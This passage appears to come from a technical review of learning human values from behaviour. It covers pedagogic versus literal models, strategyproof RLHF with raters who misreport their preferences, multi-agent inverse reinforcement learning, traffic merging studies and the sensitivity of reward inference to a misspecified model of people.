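People may also adapt their behaviour to help whoever is learning from it. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats value learning as a game between a person and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The robot therefore has a reason to learn from the person's actions, and the person has a reason to make those actions easy to learn from.

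Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, study what happens when the robot is wrong about whether the person is teaching. A literal person just does what is best for the task, and a literal robot assumes that people behave this way. A pedagogic person chooses actions to inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that people do this.

In one of their examples, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is fine but doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot initially thinks grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, then sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot puts the chance that grass is allowed at 1/3, while a pedagogic robot is certain that it is forbidden.

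To see what each mistake costs, suppose the robot can then take a shortcut across the grass. The shortcut is worth 3 to both players if grass is allowed and −1 if it isn't, and staying off the grass is worth 0. At a probability of 1/3, the shortcut is worth 1/3 on average, so a literal robot takes it. These are the average payoffs over both possibilities:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
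| Literal person | 1 | 0.75 |
| Pedagogic person | 1 | 1.5 |

Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairs always come in this order, though some may tie. If H₀ and H₁ are the literal and pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ are the literal and pedagogic robot, and U is the shared payoff, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. A robot that wrongly assumes people are literal therefore does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes they are teaching. Teaching helps even a robot that interprets actions literally, but a robot that assumes people are teaching will mistake a literal person's ordinary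 actions for deliberate signals.

The theorem alone doesn't establish Milli and Dragan's conclusion that the literal assumption may be safer, because it compares what the mismatched pairs earn, not how much each loses by being mismatched. In the grass example, wrongly assuming that the person is literal loses 0.5 compared with the right assumption, while wrongly assuming that she is teaching loses only 0.25. A robot that assigned more than a 1/3 probability to meeting a teacher would do better to assume teaching.

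Milli and Dragan's evidence from real people is more persuasive. In an experiment by Ho and colleagues, 60 participants moved across a grid where each tile colour was either safe or lost them points. Some were paid only for their own score, while others also earned a bonus based on how well another person did after watching them. Milli and Dragan gave these demonstrations to simulated robots, which had to work out which colours were safe. The literal robot was more accurate even with participants who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot did clearly worse with people who weren't trying to teach than the literal robot did with people who were.

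One reason is that the literal model described 30% of the people in the teaching group better than the model of a teacher did. In simulations, a mixture like this reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot's. That drop was too small to explain the whole result, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted the demonstrations better did not help. Milli and Dragan use a small example to explain how this can happen. Suppose people with one goal sometimes do something that people with another goal never do. The robot can identify the goal from that action, even if its model is badly wrong about how often the action occurs. Correcting that frequency improves the model's predictions but not the robot's inferences about values. If the correction makes the model less accurate about ambiguous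 actions, those inferences get worse.

The steps from literal to pedagogic resemble level-k reasoning, since each responds to the one before, and Milli and Dragan's ranking holds for any two neighbouring steps. But a level-0 player usually chooses at random, while a literal person acts on her values, so a robot can learn from her even if she isn't thinking about the robot. The ranking also depends on the person and the robot having the same objective. It isn't guaranteed to hold for someone reading school applications, because a family that wants a place at A gains nothing from helping the district find the best allocation for everyone.

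### Raters who exaggerate

People who help train an AI model may not all want the same thing either. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of the model's responses. Developers fit a reward function to these choices and then train the model to earn a high reward. They usually assume that raters follow the logit rule with a precision of 1. This treats raters as literal, although some may care more about how the model will turn out than about giving accurate answers.

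Suppose five raters disagree about whether a model should give long answers. For four of them, a long answer is worth 1 less than a short one, and for the fifth it is worth 2 more. The average difference is −0.4, so a developer who wants the highest average value will train the model to give short answers. But if the fifth rater makes comparisons as if a long answer were worth 5 more than a short one, the developer's estimate of the average becomes 0.2 and the model is trained to give long answers. The developer has overestimated how much the fifth rater likes long answers, and the raters as a group are worse off.

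Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that such manipulation can do far more damage than this. They assume that each rater's values are a weighted sum of known features of the model's behaviour, and that a rater can answer as if her weights were different. They prove that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one of these methods, a single strategic rater can reduce the learned policy's average value to the group to almost nothing, even when the best policy would have achieved nearly the maximum. In their example, she does this by pretending to care strongly about a feature that none of the raters cares about.

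The method can be made strategyproof, but it may then perform much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves only 1/k of the best possible average value in the worst case, however much data it has. They prove this by treating RLHF as an election in which the raters vote on what the model should do. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or only ever choose between the same two options.

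Either kind of rule can pick a policy far worse than the best one available. Suppose there are ten raters and the developer always follows the first. One policy is worth 1 to that rater and nothing to the others, while another is worth 0.99 to all ten. The developer picks the policy with an average value of 0.1 over the one with an average of 0.99. A rule limited to two options does just as badly when both are worthless and a third is good. These are worst cases, so a strategyproof method could do much better when raters mostly agree.

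Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by adding assumptions and accepting a small incentive to misreport. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it finds each policy's lowest plausible average value and chooses the policy for which that value is highest. In the example about long answers, the median is −1 whatever the fifth rater says, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

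The method requires that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently of the others. This would fail if, for instance, answers could not be both brief and thorough. When the requirement holds, the most a rater can gain by misreporting is roughly proportional to

κ√(d/n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, and κ is smaller when those comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour well. Four times as many comparisons would halve the incentive.

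Under further assumptions, the shortfall from the best possible average value is at most roughly proportional to

√(d/k) + κ*k√(d/n),

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. To keep the second from growing when the number of raters doubles, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons.

The median also does not reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose three of the five raters value a long answer at 1 less than a short one, and the other two value it at 4 more. Long answers are better by 1 on average, but the median is −1, so the model gives short ones. Having thousands of raters in the same proportions would not change this, so the assumptions behind the guarantee must rule out groups like this one. School districts face much the same choice between the Boston mechanism, which responds to the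 strength of families' preferences but rewards strategy, and deferred acceptance, which does neither.

These results concern what raters could gain by misreporting, and don't show how many would try. Removing the incentive to misreport also doesn't ensure that feedback is accurate. In Nisan and Noti's advertising experiment, players' bids differed from their true values even under the rule that made honest bidding the best strategy.

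## Reward learning from group behaviour in AI

AI researchers try to learn what people want from raters' answers to questions, and also by watching people deal with each other, for example in traffic. The main tool for learning from such interactions is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour over time. Researchers first developed it for one person acting alone. With several people, the analyst again has to assume what each expects of the others.

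The usual setting is a Markov game. At each moment the world is in some state, such as the positions and speeds of the cars on a road. Everyone chooses an action, and the actions together determine how the state changes, perhaps with some randomness. Each person i tries to maximise the expected value of

r_i(now) + γ r_i(one step later) + γ² r_i(two steps later) + …,

where r_i is the person's reward and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the next step counts compared with this one. The value of an action therefore depends on what the others do now and on what they will do for the rest of the interaction.

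### Responding to what the others just did

Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) introduced MA-AIRL, a method that works in large games, in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. To allow for players' mistakes, they proposed the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium, in which players take turns revising their actions, each choosing by the logit rule while the others' actions stay fixed.

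Suppose x is 3 and the precision is 1. If Bob is at A, Ann picks A with probability e³/(e³ + 1), or about 95%. If he is at B, she picks A with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. Bob then reconsiders given Ann's new choice, and so on. After many turns, the probabilities of the four combinations settle into a long-run distribution, which is the equilibrium. Ann and Bob would be together in about 90% of weeks, compared with 45% in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

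The long-run distribution generally has no simple formula, but the probability of each player's action given the others' actions does. Yu and colleagues therefore fit those conditional probabilities, and proved that with enough data this leads to the same answer. For Ann, at a precision of 1, it gives

x = ln(frequency of both at A / frequency of only Bob at A).

That is ln(15/10) ≈ 0.41 when she and Bob choose independently, and ln(20/5) ≈ 1.39 from the correlated record. QRE gave x = 4.62 from the independent record at the same precision. The estimates differ because Ann is now assumed to respond to where Bob is, which she can't know when she sets out. The record provides some evidence that this assumption is wrong, because the assumption implies that Ann goes to A only 27% of the time when Bob is at B, but she goes there 60% of the time. The assumption is more reasonable for drivers, who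 can see each other and adjust within a second.

To find the rewards, MA-AIRL repeats these steps:

1. Simulate the agents using the current guess at each one's policy, which is a rule for choosing actions in each state.
2. For each agent, train a classifier to tell demonstrated actions from simulated ones. Its estimate that an action is genuine has the form e^f/(e^f + q), where q is the probability of the action under the current policy and f is a function to be learned.
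3. Retrain each policy to maximise f − ln q, which favours actions that look genuine but also rewards variety.

When the classifier can no longer tell the two apart, it outputs 1/2, so f equals ln q. This f mixes the immediate reward with how promising the next state is. To separate them, the method splits f into g + γh(next state) − h(current state) and uses g as the reward.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks with 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each. In one task, an agent tried to reach a landmark while an adversary tried to keep it away. The correlation between the learned and true rewards averaged 0.69, which means the learned rewards accounted for about half of the variation in the true ones. An older method based on Nash equilibrium averaged 0.45. The demonstrators were computer programs trained to earn high rewards, so the test doesn't show whether the behavioural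 assumption describes people well.

### Moving the assumption into the beliefs

A method from October 2026 makes the role of beliefs explicit. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, point out that someone who moves at the same time as the others cannot respond to their actual actions, only to a prediction of them. If μ_i is agent i's belief about the others and Q_i is the long-run value of a combination of actions, then the value of agent i's own action is

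Q̄_i(s, a_i) = Σ μ_i(a_−i | s) Q_i(s, a_i, a_−i),

and the agent chooses by the logit rule applied to Q̄_i. If every μ_i matches how the others really behave, the result is QRE. If μ_i describes players who reason one step less, it is quantal level-k. The formula for rewards stays the same, so an analyst can switch assumptions by changing only the belief. For Ann, a belief of 25% gives 4.62 and a belief of 50% gives 1.81.

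This makes the assumption easier to see but doesn't show which belief is right. When fitting the method, Zhang and colleagues set each agent's belief to match the others' observed behaviour, so their reported rewards still depend on those beliefs being correct. They leave inferring beliefs and rewards together to future work. They look for rewards under which the observed actions are more likely than the alternatives, and don't claim to find the one true reward function.

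Unlike MA-AIRL, the method needs only a fixed set of recordings and no simulator. It describes each state by a list of learned features and gives each agent its own weights on them. It then learns how much of each feature an action leads to over time, averaged over the other agents' actions. In one simulated game, two agents could collect private gems worth 1 or cooperate to collect a purple gem worth 6. Half the demonstrations were cooperative and half competitive. MA-AIRL learned only the competitive behaviour and earned 0.52 on average, while the new method earned 2.95 and the demonstrators 3.58. In games where agents could move by any amount in any direction, the correlation between learned and true rewards ranged from 0.34 to 0.83 across agents and games.

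Zhang and colleagues also studied five pairs of mice that had to go to the same place to get a reward. One mouse in each pair tended to lead and the other to follow. The leader's inferred rewards depended mainly on its own location, and the follower's on being close to its partner. Followers may like company, or they may want only the reward and stay close because they expect their partner to go to the right place. The analysis allowed rewards to depend only on the animals' positions and the distance between them, so this second motive could easily appear in the results as a preference for closeness.

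### Merging into traffic

Much of the work on people rather than programs concerns driving. Schwarting and colleagues introduced social value orientation to robotics in 2019, according to *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024). Social value orientation measures how much someone cares about others compared with themselves. *RACE-SM* (2024) describes it as an angle φ, which we can turn into a reward by writing

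cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward.

A selfish driver has an angle φ of 0°, and one who cares equally about their own reward and the other driver's has an angle of 45°. The altruism weight α used earlier is tan φ. Schwarting and colleagues inferred how cooperative each driver was from the paths they took when merging onto highways and turning left across traffic. They then planned an autonomous car's path using Nash equilibrium and a Stackelberg model, in which one driver commits first and the other responds.

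The inferred angle depends on what drivers expect of each other. Suppose letting another car in delays a driver by 2 seconds and saves the other driver 6. If she is sure the other car would otherwise wait, she yields only if her altruism weight is at least 1/3, which is an angle of about 18°. But suppose she is selfish and thinks there is a 10% chance that the other car will force its way in, causing a near miss that she would accept a 30-second delay to avoid. Yielding then delays her by 2 seconds but avoids a risk she considers as bad as a 3-second delay, so she yields. An analyst who wrongly assumed that she expected the other car to wait would mistake her caution for altruism.

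An observer can confuse a person's own goals with their concern for others. A driver who slows down may be courteous or may just dislike being close to other cars. The model in *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) has separate unknowns for a driver's personal goals and cooperativeness.

Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, instead allowed drivers to differ in how many steps ahead they reason. In their quantal level-k model, a level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary objects. The method starts with a guess at each driver's rewards and predicts how drivers at each level would behave. It then estimates each driver's level from how well those predictions match the driver's actions, adjusts the rewards to make all the observed actions more likely,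 and repeats.

Tian and colleagues took 45 real interactions in which one car had to merge into another's lane, and used 30 to learn the rewards and 15 to test them. The rewards were weighted sums of progress, comfort and safety. They compared their method with one that assumed everyone reasons one step ahead and one that assigned each driver the role of leader or follower in advance. The inferred rewards changed with the assumption:

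| Assumption | Merging driver | Driver already in the lane | Yield decisions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels inferred from the data | Balances all three | Mostly progress and comfort | 93% |
| Everyone reasons one step ahead | Mostly safety and comfort | Mostly safety and comfort | 73% |
| Fixed leader and follower | Mostly safety and comfort | Safety in some runs, progress in others | 60% |

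In one test interaction, the one-step assumption led both simulated drivers to give way and get stuck until the merging car ran out of road. Inferring the levels avoided this and produced paths closer to the real ones.

These results only weakly favour letting drivers differ. There were 15 test interactions, so the first two percentages correspond to 14 and 11 correct predictions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nobody knew the drivers' true rewards, and although Tian and colleagues find it plausible that a driver with the right of way would leave safety to the other driver, that is not independent evidence that the inferred weights are correct. Their method recovered rewards well in simulations where the true rewards were known, as expected, because the simulated drivers followed the model it assumes.

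The two approaches can also explain the same behaviour differently. Tian and colleagues' rewards contain no concern for the other driver, so their method must attribute a kind act to safety, comfort, noise or the driver's level of reasoning. A method that infers social value orientation under Nash equilibrium does not model shallow reasoning, so it may attribute a misjudgement to kindness or hostility. Changing who drives with whom could help separate these explanations, as it did in the work on identifying altruism.

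### Two errors that cancel out

A method can get both the values and the beliefs wrong and still predict behaviour perfectly. At a given precision, Ann's behaviour under the logit rule depends only on the product (1 + x)q, where q is the probability she assigns to Bob being at A. Suppose she knows that Bob goes to A 25% of the time, her precision is 1 and x is really 4.62. An AI system that assumes she expects him there half the time infers that x is 1.81. The product is about 1.41 either way, so the system correctly predicts that she will go to A 60% of the time. Testing the system on new weeks won't reveal these errors if Bob behaves as before.

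Now suppose Ann has a new partner who goes to A 75% of the time. She learns this, and her other values stay the same. The table shows how often she goes to A, and what the system predicts both if it keeps its wrong belief and if it corrects the belief without relearning x.

| Partner's frequency at A | What Ann does | Prediction, wrong belief and x = 1.81 | Prediction, correct belief and x = 1.81 |
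|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60% | 60% | 43% |
| 75% | 96% | 60% | 75% |

With the original partner, correcting only the belief makes the prediction worse, because the error in the belief had been cancelling the error in x. A developer who tested this correction on the old data might reject it.

Changing the rules can also expose the error. Suppose values are in dollars and an AI assistant can pay $2 to move a guaranteed meeting with Bob from B to A. The move is worth $3.62 to Ann, so the assistant should pay, but it thinks the move is worth $0.81 and declines. Nobody has to guess where anyone will be, so Ann's beliefs no longer matter and the full error in x affects the decision.

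This is less of a problem if the aim is only to imitate people in the same situation. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that imitation doesn't require the inferred preferences to be the real ones. But an AI system that acts on what it has learned often changes the situation. For example, drivers may treat an autonomous car differently from a human-driven one, and rewards learned from people driving among people then have to work in a new game.

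### How far a wrong model distorts the rewards

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters whether small mistakes in the model lead to only small mistakes in the inferred rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved two results about this for a person acting alone.

The error in the inferred rewards can be very large even if the assumed model of the person is almost correct. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a steering wheel, Hong and colleagues can construct a true model of the person that is as close as they like to the assumed one but leads to a large error. The construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which they argue is unlikely to happen in practice.

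The good news requires an extra condition, that the logarithm of each choice probability curves downward by at least some amount c as the unknown rewards change. This rules out, for example, an action that becomes less likely as a reward rises and then more likely again. If θ is the true list of reward parameters, θ̃ is the inferred one and D measures how much the true and assumed choice probabilities differ, then on average

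‖θ̃ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c)D.

Improving the model of behaviour therefore tightens the limit on the error. The limit's usefulness depends on c. Suppose we know that Ann's x is between 0 and 10. She actually expects Bob at A 25% of the time. If the system's estimate is 26%, D is about 0.0004 and the error is at most 0.31. The actual error is 0.22. If the estimate is 50%, D is about 0.20 and the limit is 12, which is no help because x's range is only 10 wide. The actual error is 2.8.

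Hong and colleagues also consider people who misjudge how their actions affect the world. Bob is part of the world from Ann's point of view, so their result suggests what can happen when an analyst is wrong about Ann's beliefs. Their upper limit on D is proportional to the error about the world times 1/(1 − γ)². With a γ of 0.9, this limit is 100 times as large as for a single decision, because a small mistake about what happens next can affect the value of every later step. Actual errors may be much smaller.

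In simulations with short-sighted or overconfident agents, more accurate models of behaviour led to more accurate inferred rewards. Hong and colleagues then collected demonstrations from 10 people landing a simulated spacecraft, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. They trained a program to imitate these people and treated it as the true model of their behaviour. As the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards the imitation, the error in the inferred reward fell. This is encouraging, but the only unknown was the landing pad's location, and nobody had to predict what anyone else would do.

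Skalse and Abate are much more pessimistic. They object to measuring errors by the distance between reward parameters. Rewards of 0.01 for A and 0 for B are very close to rewards of 0 for A and 0.01 for B, but the best action is different. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 changes the parameters far more but leaves the best action the same. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They then ask which mistakes in the behavioural model keep the error small whatever the true rewards are, and conclude that even very mild mistakes can lead to very large errors.

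The two papers are compatible, because Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that covers every case, while Hong and colleagues describe what happens on average under favourable conditions. A developer who can't check those conditions shouldn't rely on the more optimistic result.

It also matters what kind of mistakes an observer assumes people make. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming people were noisily rational harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person may take a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. An observer who assumes the person can see both will underestimate how much the person values the distant one.

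More data may not correct for a wrong equilibrium assumption. In one of Aguirre Salazar and colleagues' simulations, the players followed a correlated equilibrium, and the true weights were 0.3 and 0.7 for one player and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other. As the number of observations rose from 500 to 1,000 to 2,000, the average error of the estimator that assumed correlated equilibrium fell from 0.133 to 0.114 to 0.084. The estimator that assumed players respond imperfectly to each other's last action had average errors of 0.155, 0.433 and 0.131. Guessing 0.5 for every weight would have given an average error of 0.15.

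### When the rules are unknown

Ann's analyst knows that Ann and Bob choose between two concerts and want to meet. Someone who studies social media posts may know only part of the game. They may not know who the writer expects to read a post, how the platform decides what to show, or what the writer gains from attention.

An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, try to infer the rules from behaviour. They want to find an unknown function that turns everyone's actions into payoffs, such as a platform's formula for bonuses or a city's system of tolls. They assume a learning rule like Hedge, except that each action's score gives more weight to recent rounds:

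new score = (1 − η) × old score + η × what the action would have earned,

where η is the speed of learning. People then choose by the logit rule, using these scores. The method proposes a payoff function, works out what each action would have earned under it, predicts the next choices and adjusts the function to improve the predictions. It can use behaviour that is still changing, which an equilibrium method would have to discard.

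As with Ann, choices reveal only differences in payoff, and the estimated size of those differences depends on the assumed precision. An and Du tested the method on simulated learners in games of three to 300 players. It recovered the payoff differences well when it assumed the right learning rule. With the wrong settings for that rule, such as the wrong precision, it badly mispredicted how differently configured learners would behave. Knowing the general form of a toll or subsidy in advance made the estimates more accurate.

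An and Du's approach attributes behaviour to the rules, whereas inverse reinforcement learning usually attributes it to people's rewards. Neither can separate the two from choices alone. Suppose someone writes an angry post 73% of the time and a calm one 27% of the time. At a precision of 1, anger is worth about 1 more to them than calm. The whole difference could come from the extra likes that angry posts get, or from the satisfaction of expressing anger. If the platform hid the likes and the share of angry posts fell to 62%, the difference would shrink to about 0.5, so likes would explain roughly half of the original difference. This assumes that the writer's precision, mood and expected audience stay the same. Deliberately varying what people see, as in the active probing described earlier, is therefore more informative than collecting more posts under the same rules.

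In negotiations, an observer often doesn't know what else people could have chosen. Suppose a woman sells a bicycle for $80. An observer who thinks she could have sold it to someone else for $100 may conclude that she wanted to help the buyer. But if the other offer had already fallen through, she may have taken the best price available. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies mistakes of this kind. In the most extreme case, the observer mistakes the best option a person had for the worst, and infers nearly the opposite of what the person wants.

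Votes and bids usually have clearer rules, but an analyst rarely knows which candidates a voter thought could win, and advertising platforms may keep their ranking formulas secret. Votes on online posts are harder to interpret, because people may vote to express approval, to change what others see or to please their friends.

Laboratory auctions let researchers directly test values inferred from bids by comparing them with values known independently. No comparable test seems to exist for values inferred from real posts, everyday negotiations or online votes, and the evidence from traffic, mice and simulated learners can't fill this gap. Researchers could partly fill it by building a small platform, paying participants according to assigned values, and hiding the ranking rule from the analyst. They could then change the rule or the audience and check whether the inferred values still predicted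 what people did.
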